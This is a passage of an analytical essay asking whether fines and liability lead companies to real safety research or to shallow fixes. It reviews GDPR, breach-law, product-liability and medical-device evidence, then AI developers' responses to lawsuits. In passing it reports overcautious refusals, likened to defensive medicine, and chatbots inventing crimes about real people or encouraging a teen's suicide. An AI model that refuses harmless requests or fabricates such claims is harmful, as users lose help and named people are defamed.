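| TikTok | 2025 | €530m | Sending data to China | Under appeal |
| Meta (Instagram) | 2022 | €405m | Children's data | Under appeal |
| Google | 2026 | €403m | Location data | Under appeal |

Governments have collected little of this money. Ireland has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half of 1%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). One €17 million payment by Meta makes up about 85% of the money collected, going by the list of decisions on the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page. An Irish fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal delays collection until the case is over.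 Technology companies have challenged 13 of 15 Irish decisions, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

Companies do treat these fines as real. Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for them (The Irish Times, *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines*, 2026). But delay makes a fine cheaper. At a 10% discount rate, paying its €1.2 billion fine after five years, without interest, would cost Meta the equivalent of paying €745 million at the start.

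The Amazon case suggests that an order can change a company's conduct even if a court annuls the fine. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, had fined Amazon and ordered it to change its advertising practices (CNPD, 2026). A court annulled the fine because the regulator had not examined whether Amazon was at fault, but it upheld most of the findings and noted that Amazon had already complied with the order. According to the law firm CMS, Amazon had switched from claiming a "legitimate interest" in using people's data to asking for their consent. The threat of the fine may still have contributed to this change, since Amazon couldn't have known that a court would annul it.

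### Less data or more notices?

Most studies of the GDPR measure what happened when the law took effect, before regulators had imposed any large fines. They measure the combined effect of the new duties and the threat of penalties.

The most visible change was in what companies told people. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) monitored more than 6,000 popular websites across the EU and found that the share with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect in May.

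In *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024) studied the privacy policies of a large sample of German companies. The GDPR requires these policies to contain certain information, which a regulator can easily check, and to be easy to understand, which is harder to check. The companies added information to their policies but did not make them more readable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work predicts this pattern. Policies were more readable where the regulator had a larger budget, which suggests that a better-funded regulator can partly correct the problem.

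There is also evidence that companies changed more than their notices. Websites often use outside vendors for advertising and audience measurement, and many of these vendors collect visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, which left Google and Facebook with a larger share. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, but vendor use remained lower in advertising, the category that regulators had examined most closely.

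*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of a lasting change. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. The GDPR led European companies to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing, which they couldn't have achieved just by rewriting their privacy notices. But the records don't show whether the companies deleted the data that posed the greatest risk to people, and some may have moved data to another provider.

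These studies don't isolate the effect of fining one company on the behaviour of others. For water pollution, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the mill's state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. But a regulator can measure a mill's discharges directly. The effect is probably weaker when a GDPR fine spends years in court and punishes conduct that outsiders can't easily see.

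### The cost in new products

The GDPR also seems to have discouraged companies from offering products at all. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. In its model of the market, consumers lose about a third of the benefit they would otherwise get from apps. Some of the departed apps may have been careless with data, and the estimate doesn't count what people gained in privacy.

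Investors became more cautious too. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. The first version of the study (2018) found that the number of EU deals fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. It covered only the law's first few months, when uncertainty about it was greatest.

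Among the five responses, leaving the market is an extreme form of access restriction. An AI penalty with similar effects would prevent some incidents without anyone learning how to make a model safer. It could also leave a few large developers with more of the market. Those companies are the most able to pay for alignment research, but these studies don't show that they would.

### Did breach penalties improve security?

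Data security is probably the closest parallel to AI safety. A flaw in a server can be harmless for years until an attacker finds it. The company can look for such flaws, or wait for a breach and fix the flaw the attacker used.

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their data, and most other states later did the same at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences in timing to compare states before and after adoption, with identity-theft figures from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. Companies may have improved their security, but people who received a notice may also have protected themselves, for instance by cancelling a card.

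In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured security more directly, using the age of companies' web-server software. Old software often has known flaws, so its age roughly indicates how much care a company takes with security. California's disclosure law led companies there to use slightly newer software. But updating software is a well-known precaution, so even a large effect wouldn't show that companies had looked for flaws nobody knew about.

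European breach figures can't settle whether fines improved companies' security. Companies reported an average of 443 breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from the year before. DLA Piper could not identify the cause, but lists more cyberattacks, media attention and new reporting laws as possible explanations. A regulator that judged security by the number of reports could mistake a company that reports its breaches honestly for one that is careless about security.

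Large penalties after a breach can produce spending on security. In 2017 attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had failed to install an available software update. Its 2019 settlements were worth up to $700 million, and one of them also required it to spend at least $1 billion over five years on security in general, not just on the flaw the attackers had used. Because a court-approved settlement required this spending, it isn't evidence that damages alone would have led Equifax to choose it.

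Extra security can also harm patients. *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) compared American hospitals with and without a data breach. In the three years after a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart test, and deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. One plausible reason is that additional logins and checks slowed doctors down. An AI filter that refuses a nurse's question about overdoses can likewise protect the developer but harm patients.

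### Investigations run by lawyers

After a breach, a company needs to find out how the attackers got in, but plaintiffs may be able to use the answer to prove that the company was careless. American law protects from disclosure confidential communications between a company and its lawyers (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared because of expected litigation (the work-product doctrine). A company therefore has a reason to let its lawyers run the investigation.

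Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that a company's outside lawyers often hire the technical investigators and control what they write down. Some lawyers ask for no written report, or for one without recommendations, because advice on how to improve security can look like an admission that security was poor. Lawyers also restrict who sees the findings, so the company's own security staff may not get a full account, and insurers may not learn which precautions would have prevented the breach.

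A case against the bank Capital One shows why lawyers are so careful with breach reports. After a 2019 breach, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs the report, reasoning that the bank would probably have commissioned a similar one for ordinary business reasons. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees and several regulators. The more widely a company uses a report to improve its security, the harder it is to argue that the report was only for a lawsuit.

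The interviews show how the practice works but not how many breaches it causes. They are still the best evidence that liability can discourage a company from learning about its own product. The earlier numerical example assumed that research findings could raise a developer's expected penalty. Schwarcz and colleagues found that companies acted on a similar fear, which somewhat weakened their own security.

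*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documenting safety work reduces liability for responsible AI developers, because it helps them show that they took reasonable care. But documentation can also increase liability. A record of precautions written before an accident helps the defence in a negligence case, while an analysis of what went wrong, written afterwards, mostly helps the plaintiff. Unfortunately, other developers could learn more from the analysis.

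An AI developer investigating why its chatbot encouraged a suicide would face the same choice. It could ask its alignment team for a full written explanation, or ask its lawyers to find out just enough to prepare a defence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims over AI agents. That would give a company a reason to write the lessons down, but it might resist unless the law prevented plaintiffs from obtaining the report.

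### Penalties that changed the engineering

Some penalties have led companies to do work that went well beyond privacy notices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The settlement also required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, scan its systems for unprotected passwords and submit to regular independent assessments. By January 2025 the company, now called Meta, said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme.

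This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful hypothesis, because engineers had to look for problems before anyone complained. But spending doesn't prove that users' data became safer. A 2012 FTC order already required Facebook to have a privacy programme and outside audits. In 2017 the auditor judged Facebook's controls effective, although Cambridge Analytica had already obtained the data. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the newer order either, but Meta disputed this.

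Google made a deeper change to how it stores location data. In 2022 it agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 American states that accused it of misleading users about tracking. A year later it announced that it would move its record of users' past locations from its own servers to their phones, which would leave it without a central record to misuse or leak. The lawsuits may have contributed to the decision, but so may the many police requests to search those records. Google still uses other location data.

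In November 2026, the Italian regulator, the Garante, fined Meta over a Facebook feature that read the photos on Android phones to suggest pictures to post (Wraight, 2026, *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos*). It imposed the fine under separate privacy rules rather than the GDPR. Meta had 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask for specific consent. These changes are narrower than Google's, but a default can matter a great deal because most people never change it. Meta had already made some changes after the complaint, but the Garante considered them late and limited to people who updated the app.

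### Italy's orders against chatbots

The Garante was also the first European regulator to act against ChatGPT. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later. By then OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante had not yet imposed a fine, so the brief loss of the Italian market was evidently enough to prompt these changes.

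Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided in November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million and announced the fine in December. Its accusations included training models on personal data without a legal basis and failing to report a data breach. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether the accusations were true, so OpenAI avoided the fine without having to defend how it trained its models. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become its recognised EU base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland, where regulators could still take it up.

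The Garante took a similar approach to Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using the data and had not checked users' ages. It added an age check after the order, but the Garante found the check inadequate.

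Regulators have also obtained changes through negotiation. After talks with the Irish regulator in 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Before going ahead almost a year later, it added clearer notices, an easier way to object, output filters and measures to remove identifying details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the Irish regulator took it to court.

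The table groups the main responses under the closest of the five types. Limits on training data don't fit any type well, because they change what a model learns, as retraining does, but don't teach it to behave differently.

| Company | Response | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies after a breach | Let lawyers control the investigation | Legal defence |
| OpenAI | Challenged the Garante's jurisdiction | Legal defence |
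| OpenAI | Added a privacy notice | Legal defence |
| OpenAI and Luka | Added age checks | Access restriction |
| Amazon | Asked for consent to use data for advertising | Access restriction |
| Meta | Filtered the outputs of its AI models | Output filtering |
| OpenAI and X | Kept some people's data out of training | Behavioural retraining, loosely |
| Facebook | Reviewed products for privacy risks before launch | Alignment research, loosely |
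| Google | Stopped keeping a central location record | Alignment research, loosely |

None of the AI developers' responses comes close to alignment research. The 2023 order came nearest to requiring it, because the GDPR also gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, and ChatGPT sometimes invents facts about real people. OpenAI told the Garante that correcting such errors was technically impossible at the time, and offered a way to request deletion instead. The Garante let ChatGPT return to Italy on those terms, so OpenAI did not first have to find out why its model made things up. OpenAI later blocked ChatGPT from producing some people's names.

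## Did product liability make manufacturers do more safety research?

Data protection regulators have been penalising AI developers for only a few years. Manufacturers have paid damages for injuries caused by defective products for much longer, under product liability law. Economists can compare what these companies paid with their research spending and the number of inventions they patented. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and much of it concerns medicine, where lawsuits are common and records are good.

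### Moderate and very high liability

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in several industries between 1980 and 1984. They measured liability by each company's expected insurance costs relative to its sales, and research by R&D intensity, the share of sales a company spends on research and development.

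Companies with higher liability costs did more research, up to a point. At the average level of liability, these costs raised the share of sales that companies spent on R&D by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. At very high levels, companies with higher liability costs did less research. Ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s, according to Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*.

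Liability costs were more strongly linked to research into products than to research into ways of making them. That makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid claims of defective design. But new products also attract higher insurance premiums, so some companies may have had high liability costs because they did a lot of research. Viscusi accepts in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect are hard to separate.

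In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at America's largest public companies, which Geistfeld considers the most reliable of its kind, more than half said that liability had led their company to add safety features. More than half also said it had increased research spending, but about a fifth said it had led their company not to launch a product.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why liability encourages some research and discourages the rest. A product earns b before liability and injures somebody with probability r. An injury costs the company H, so its expected profit is b − rH. The company can also pay for research with a probability x of producing a replacement, at a cost of x²/2. Its best choice is

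x = b_N − b_O + (r_O − r_N) × H

where O is the old product and N the new one. If the new product is safer, r_O is larger than r_N and a higher H leads to more research. If the new product is riskier, a higher H leads to less.

By itself, this formula doesn't produce an inverted U, because research into a safer product keeps rising with H. It does produce one if the company can also stop selling a product that loses money. Suppose the old product earns $50 million and has a 30% chance of injuring somebody. A replacement would earn the same, with a 10% chance. (Research costs x²/2 times $100 million.)

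| Cost of an injury | Profit from old product | Profit from replacement | Chance of success the company pays for | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50m | $50m | 0% | $0 |
| $100m | $20m | $40m | 20% | $2m |
| $150m | $5m | $35m | 30% | $4.5m |
| $200m | Withdrawn | $30m | 30% | $4.5m |
| $300m | Withdrawn | $20m | 20% | $2m |
| $500m | Withdrawn | $0 | 0% | $0 |

Until the cost of an injury reaches about $167 million, more liability makes the old product less attractive compared with the replacement. Above that, the company has already withdrawn the old product, so more liability only reduces what the replacement would earn. The company spends the same on research at $150 million as at $200 million, but at $200 million customers have nothing to buy until the replacement is ready.

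### When doctors or suppliers pay

A manufacturer may also do safety research because its customers are liable. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied laws that limit the liability of American doctors and hospitals. Many states cap the damages patients can win for pain and suffering. A cap leaves a doctor with less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to buy a monitor that might prevent one.

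Galasso and Luo report in their 2019 review that, between 1985 and 2005, a state's introduction of a cap on damages was associated with about 15% fewer medical-device patents there. The fall was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. The number of highest-quality patents didn't fall, so the loss to medicine was probably smaller than 15% suggests.

This could work for AI too. A hospital that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes would want a safer model, and a developer that had one could charge more for it. But the hospital would need to know which model was safer, and a model's disposition is much harder to test than a heart monitor.

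Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Widespread problems with the implants appeared late in the decade, and the many lawsuits that followed bankrupted Vitek in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied a raw material for the implants.

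DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a bill would have outweighed that revenue, however safe the material was. Many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for medical devices whose suppliers faced no threat of liability, leaving out the types of implant involved in the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Implant patents then fell substantially, and the gap grew over the next five years, apparently because device makers expected to run out of materials. Suppliers' patenting of polymers, the plastics used in implants, showed no significant change. The threat of liability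 therefore produced no visible increase in research among the suppliers who faced it, and research fell substantially among the device makers who bought from them.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of implant materials from liability if they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

### What companies do while people are suing them

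A company may respond differently to an actual lawsuit than to the general threat of one. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. They matched mass lawsuits to the type of device involved and counted each company's FDA applications for new devices.

During a lawsuit, the company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type in any given year. Lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Rivals selling the same type of device also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. Neither group introduced fewer devices of other types, and applications recovered from about the second year after the lawsuit ended.

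Research didn't slow down, and some of it moved towards safety. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and summaries of patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure". About 6.6% of the companies' medical patents contained at least one. In the areas under litigation, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points during the lawsuit and then returned to its earlier level.

That is good evidence for the hopeful hypothesis, because companies facing penalties changed their research as well as their legal defence. But we can't tell from a search for words like these whether a company developed a new alarm or discovered why an implant breaks. The extra research also lasted only as long as the lawsuit. If AI developers behaved the same way, a lawsuit might lead to a few years of work on one kind of failure.

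Devices introduced during and after lawsuits seemed safer, in that a smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk per patient.

The companies may have kept safer designs off the market for legal reasons. In some states a plaintiff can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit. Applications stayed low until the lawsuit ended, however long it lasted. If the companies had just needed time to design something better, new devices should have started to appear during the longest lawsuits.

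An AI developer would find it harder to wait seven years, because its rivals release new models every few months. But it could still make a change without describing it as a fix for the problem in the lawsuit, and other developers would then find it harder to learn from the change.

The same study found that public reports of problems with a device made a lawsuit more likely, but hidden reports had no such effect. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device send some reports to a database that it did not publish, which received 5.8 million of them. Most harmful conversations with chatbots are more like the hidden reports, since outsiders don't usually learn about them.

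### Light aircraft

The American market for small private planes is the best-known case of liability shrinking an industry. Makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) concludes that this increase cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

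In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers from liability for small aircraft aged 18 years or more. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cut-off to study accidents. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended, according to Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). The manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the improvement must have come from owners and pilots, who took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

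New aircraft sales recovered only partly. Viscusi notes that shipments reached 2,137 in 2003, well below their peak. Liability may therefore not have been the only cause of the collapse, although manufacturers remained liable for newer planes.

These studies measured accidents, so they provide little evidence about safety research. They do show that a penalty can make people less safe if it keeps new products off the market while old ones stay in use. An AI developer that runs its models on its own servers can switch off an old model, which an aircraft maker can't do with a plane it has sold. Open-weight models are more like aircraft, because people can keep running old copies whatever the developer does. Companies that use AI agents might also supervise them less if the developer always paid for the damage.

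### Defensive medicine

Doctors who fear a lawsuit may practice defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatments that protect them in court but do little for the patient. This is the closest parallel to over-blocking, because in both cases someone who could be penalized takes precautions that burden other people.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Medical spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that passed reforms directly reducing doctors' liability. Deaths and complications did not change substantially, so the extra care given before the reforms had apparently done very little for patients' health.

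Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, reached a similar result by comparing patients who could sue with patients who couldn't. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but their families can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which sent patients elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though Frakes and Gruber describe this evidence as suggestive.

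Much of the 5% seems to come from diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) likewise found that the fear of lawsuits affects diagnostic decisions more than treatment decisions. One likely reason is that a lawyer can easily point to a scan that a doctor didn't order, just as a lawyer could point to a filter that an AI developer didn't install.

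The 5% to 9% figure can't be used to estimate how many harmless requests a chatbot would refuse. Insurers pay for most extra tests, so doctors and patients have little reason to object to them. Developers, though, lose customers when their chatbots refuse too many harmless requests. But an unnecessary scan is usually added to the care a patient needs, while a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

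Malpractice liability seems to have led to both useless tests and research into safer equipment. Caps on damages were associated with fewer device patents, and other reforms that made doctors less liable reduced spending that did patients little good. Penalties on AI developers might likewise lead to more refusals and more alignment research.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worthwhile for many products. A company whose products injure people loses customers, and safety regulations already cover many products, so the threat of a lawsuit may add little incentive to make products safer. Lawsuits are also expensive, with legal expenses averaging more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. They also cite supporting studies of several widely sold products.

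Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence comes nowhere near proving the claim and that the argument leaves out several benefits of letting injured people sue.

The older studies have serious weaknesses. Geistfeld describes one that found liability had no effect on deaths in cars. That study measured liability by counting published court decisions, although most cases settle before trial. If a law had led every manufacturer to settle its cases and redesign its cars, the study would have missed the effect. Federal rules were also pushing all carmakers towards the same designs, which makes any separate effect of lawsuits hard to detect.

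Some evidence favours the sceptics. Viscusi cites a study by Rubin and Shepherd in which state reforms that limited liability were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. But that figure covers all accidents except road accidents, so it is weak evidence about how manufacturers design products.

Evidence from share prices gives some support to both sides. According to Geistfeld, several studies found that bad publicity about a product's safety reduced a company's market value by more than the lawsuit or recall cost. This supports Polinsky and Shavell's claim that markets punish unsafe products. But when the publicity came from a lawsuit, people may have learned of the danger only because somebody sued, in which case the market would have had less to react to without liability.

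Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Their objection to liability is therefore weaker for AI than for familiar consumer goods, because chatbot users can't easily tell which model is safer. It would be stronger if AI were more strictly regulated.

### Why some companies did research and others withdrew

The effect of liability depended mostly on how large it was relative to what a company earned from the product. The average manufacturer in Viscusi and Moore's study could afford both its liability costs and improvements to its products, but DuPont's legal bill was thousands of times its revenue from jaw implants. Vaccine makers had a similar problem. According to Viscusi, rising liability costs led ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines for five serious childhood diseases to leave the market. In 1986, Congress limited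 vaccine makers' liability and set up a compensation scheme in which victims don't have to prove fault.

By this measure, the largest AI developers are probably still in the range where more liability leads to more research. The $6 million award against Meta and Google was far too small to make either company withdraw a profitable product. For a small developer, a single $100 million claim could be enough to reach the point where more liability starts to reduce research. The developer of a free open-weight model may be closest to DuPont's position, since it earns little or nothing from each copy but could still be sued over one.

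Uncertainty about liability made withdrawal more likely. Viscusi counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008, including one of $145 billion against cigarette companies, and argues that such awards are too erratic for a company to work out which design would be cheaper. Insurers' premium revenue tripled during the American liability crisis of the mid-1980s, and many companies struggled to get cover. Viscusi and Moore found that industries with rapid technological change had the highest liability costs relative to sales. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, although new products may also cause more injuries.

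AI developers face both problems because their products are new and courts have decided few cases. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI over an accusation its model had invented, while one in Munich ruled against Google. The two courts applied different laws, but a company that sells the same model in both places has to plan for both outcomes.

Companies also need to know what would make a design safer. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that news coverage of radiation accidents with CT scanners led manufacturers across the industry to invent more, particularly features that reduce radiation risk. The patients had clearly received too much radiation, and engineers could measure whether a new scanner gave less.

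A second model by Galasso and Luo includes the cost of finding a safer design. During a lawsuit, a company has more reason than before to replace its product if

M × (Δ + ρL) > R

Here M is the number of customers, Δ is how much less each would now pay for the old product, ρ is the probability that a customer joins the lawsuit, L is the company's cost for each customer who joins, and R is the extra research spending needed to make the replacement safer. Suppose there are a million customers, each would pay $10 less, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining the lawsuit, at a cost to the company of $20,000 per customer who joins. The left side is then $30 million, so the lawsuit encourages any redesign that needs less than $30 million of extra research.

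An AI developer might be able to predict R fairly well if the redesign is a filter or another round of behavioural retraining. Nobody knows R for building a model that avoids flattery for the right reasons, or whether any amount of money would be enough to build one today. If a filter removed 80% of both the lawsuits and the lost sales, only $6 million would remain to justify deeper work.

Research also depended on whether the company paying damages could reduce the danger. A doctor facing a malpractice claim could buy better equipment, so inventors could profit from developing it. DuPont supplied a material for the implant but did not design it, so its surest way to avoid another lawsuit was to leave the market. Companies can also avoid paying damages by moving dangerous work into a separate firm with few assets. Geistfeld cites a study suggesting that rising liability increased the number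 of small corporations in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980.

A company like OpenAI, which trains a model and offers it directly to the public, has much more control over the danger than DuPont had. A developer looks more like DuPont when it sells access to a model and another company builds a product on it. Developers could then ask for an exemption like the one Congress gave to suppliers of implant materials. An exemption would make sense if the other company had caused the harm, for instance by removing a safeguard. But if the harm came from the way the model itself tends to behave, the exemption would protect the only company able to retrain it.

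## What have AI developers done when sued or fined?

OpenAI, Character.AI, xAI and Google have changed products after a lawsuit, an official investigation or a letter from a lawyer. Most of the changes came within weeks or months, before a court had ordered anything, so the companies were responding to penalties they expected or to bad publicity rather than to fines or damages already imposed. Product changes are much easier to observe than alignment research, which a company can expand or cut without telling anyone.

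### False statements about real people

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian town, considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions the dispute, which never reached trial.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Hood and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI unblocked another name, David Mayer, within days and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

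The technology site Ars Technica found that ChatGPT's block on certain names did not apply to developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The models could still write the names, so the block was a simple output filter. It made a lawsuit by Hood very unlikely, but it did not stop ChatGPT from inventing crimes about people whose names were not blocked. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else named Brian Hood. One researcher showed that a blocked name hidden in an image could make the chatbot stop working partway through a conversation.

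Google restricted access to a model in a similar case. In October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, had invented a rape allegation against her. Within days, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could question the model, but kept it available to developers. Blackburn had not sued, though Google was already facing a lawsuit from Robby Starbuck over similar fabrications.

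The Munich case about Google's AI Overviews led to a more demanding order. The judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026) is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) and awards no damages. If Google repeats the false statements about the two publishers, the court can fine it up to €250,000 each time or detain its managers for up to six months. Even at the maximum fine, Google would owe €1 billion only after 4,000 breaches.

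Google was slow to act on the original complaint. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google answered that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and directed the lawyer to an online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

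By the time of the judgment, the summary had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, which could mean retraining, a new filter or just an updated summary. It argued that the risk of repetition was gone. The court disagreed, because Google's algorithms might produce the old statements again and Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty attached.

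The court therefore considered both whether the offending text was gone and whether the system could repeat its mistake. The second question is closer to what an alignment researcher would want to know. But Google could also have satisfied the court with a signed promise, without understanding why its system invented the link.

The judges also said that Google could have checked each summary against the web pages it cited, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. The first source cited in both summaries was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. An automatic check for such mismatches would still be an output filter, but unlike the block on Hood's name, it would protect anyone the system might defame.

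Google's other defence was that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. DW reports that the court rejected this too because the summary made sense by itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Repeated warnings had helped OpenAI win the Walters case in Georgia, so a disclaimer, probably the cheapest response, seems to protect developers more there than in Munich.

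Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if it loses its planned appeal. A chatbot company would have a harder choice, because the generated answer is its whole service. Techdirt says some might leave any country that followed the Munich court.

Businesses that use another company's model can also have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after its chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Reporters who visited the airline's website in the month of the ruling found no chatbot.

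### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters. The company announced new safety measures the same day, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline. In December, days after two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers, with stricter filters and training to avoid romantic and other sensitive material.

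Despite these measures, more families sued in September 2025. In October, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took full effect on 25 November. In January 2026, the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms.

Character.AI thus moved from filtering and retraining to restricting access. The hopeful hypothesis predicts the reverse when shallow fixes fail. Banning under-18s probably wasn't very expensive, since the company said they made up less than a tenth of its users. Finding out why its characters encouraged an unhealthy attachment would have taken longer and might have failed, but it would also have helped adults, whom the ban doesn't protect.

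In its October announcement, Character.AI also promised to fund an independent non-profit, AI Safety Lab, to study the alignment of AI used for entertainment. How far this counts as investment in alignment depends on how much money the company then provided.

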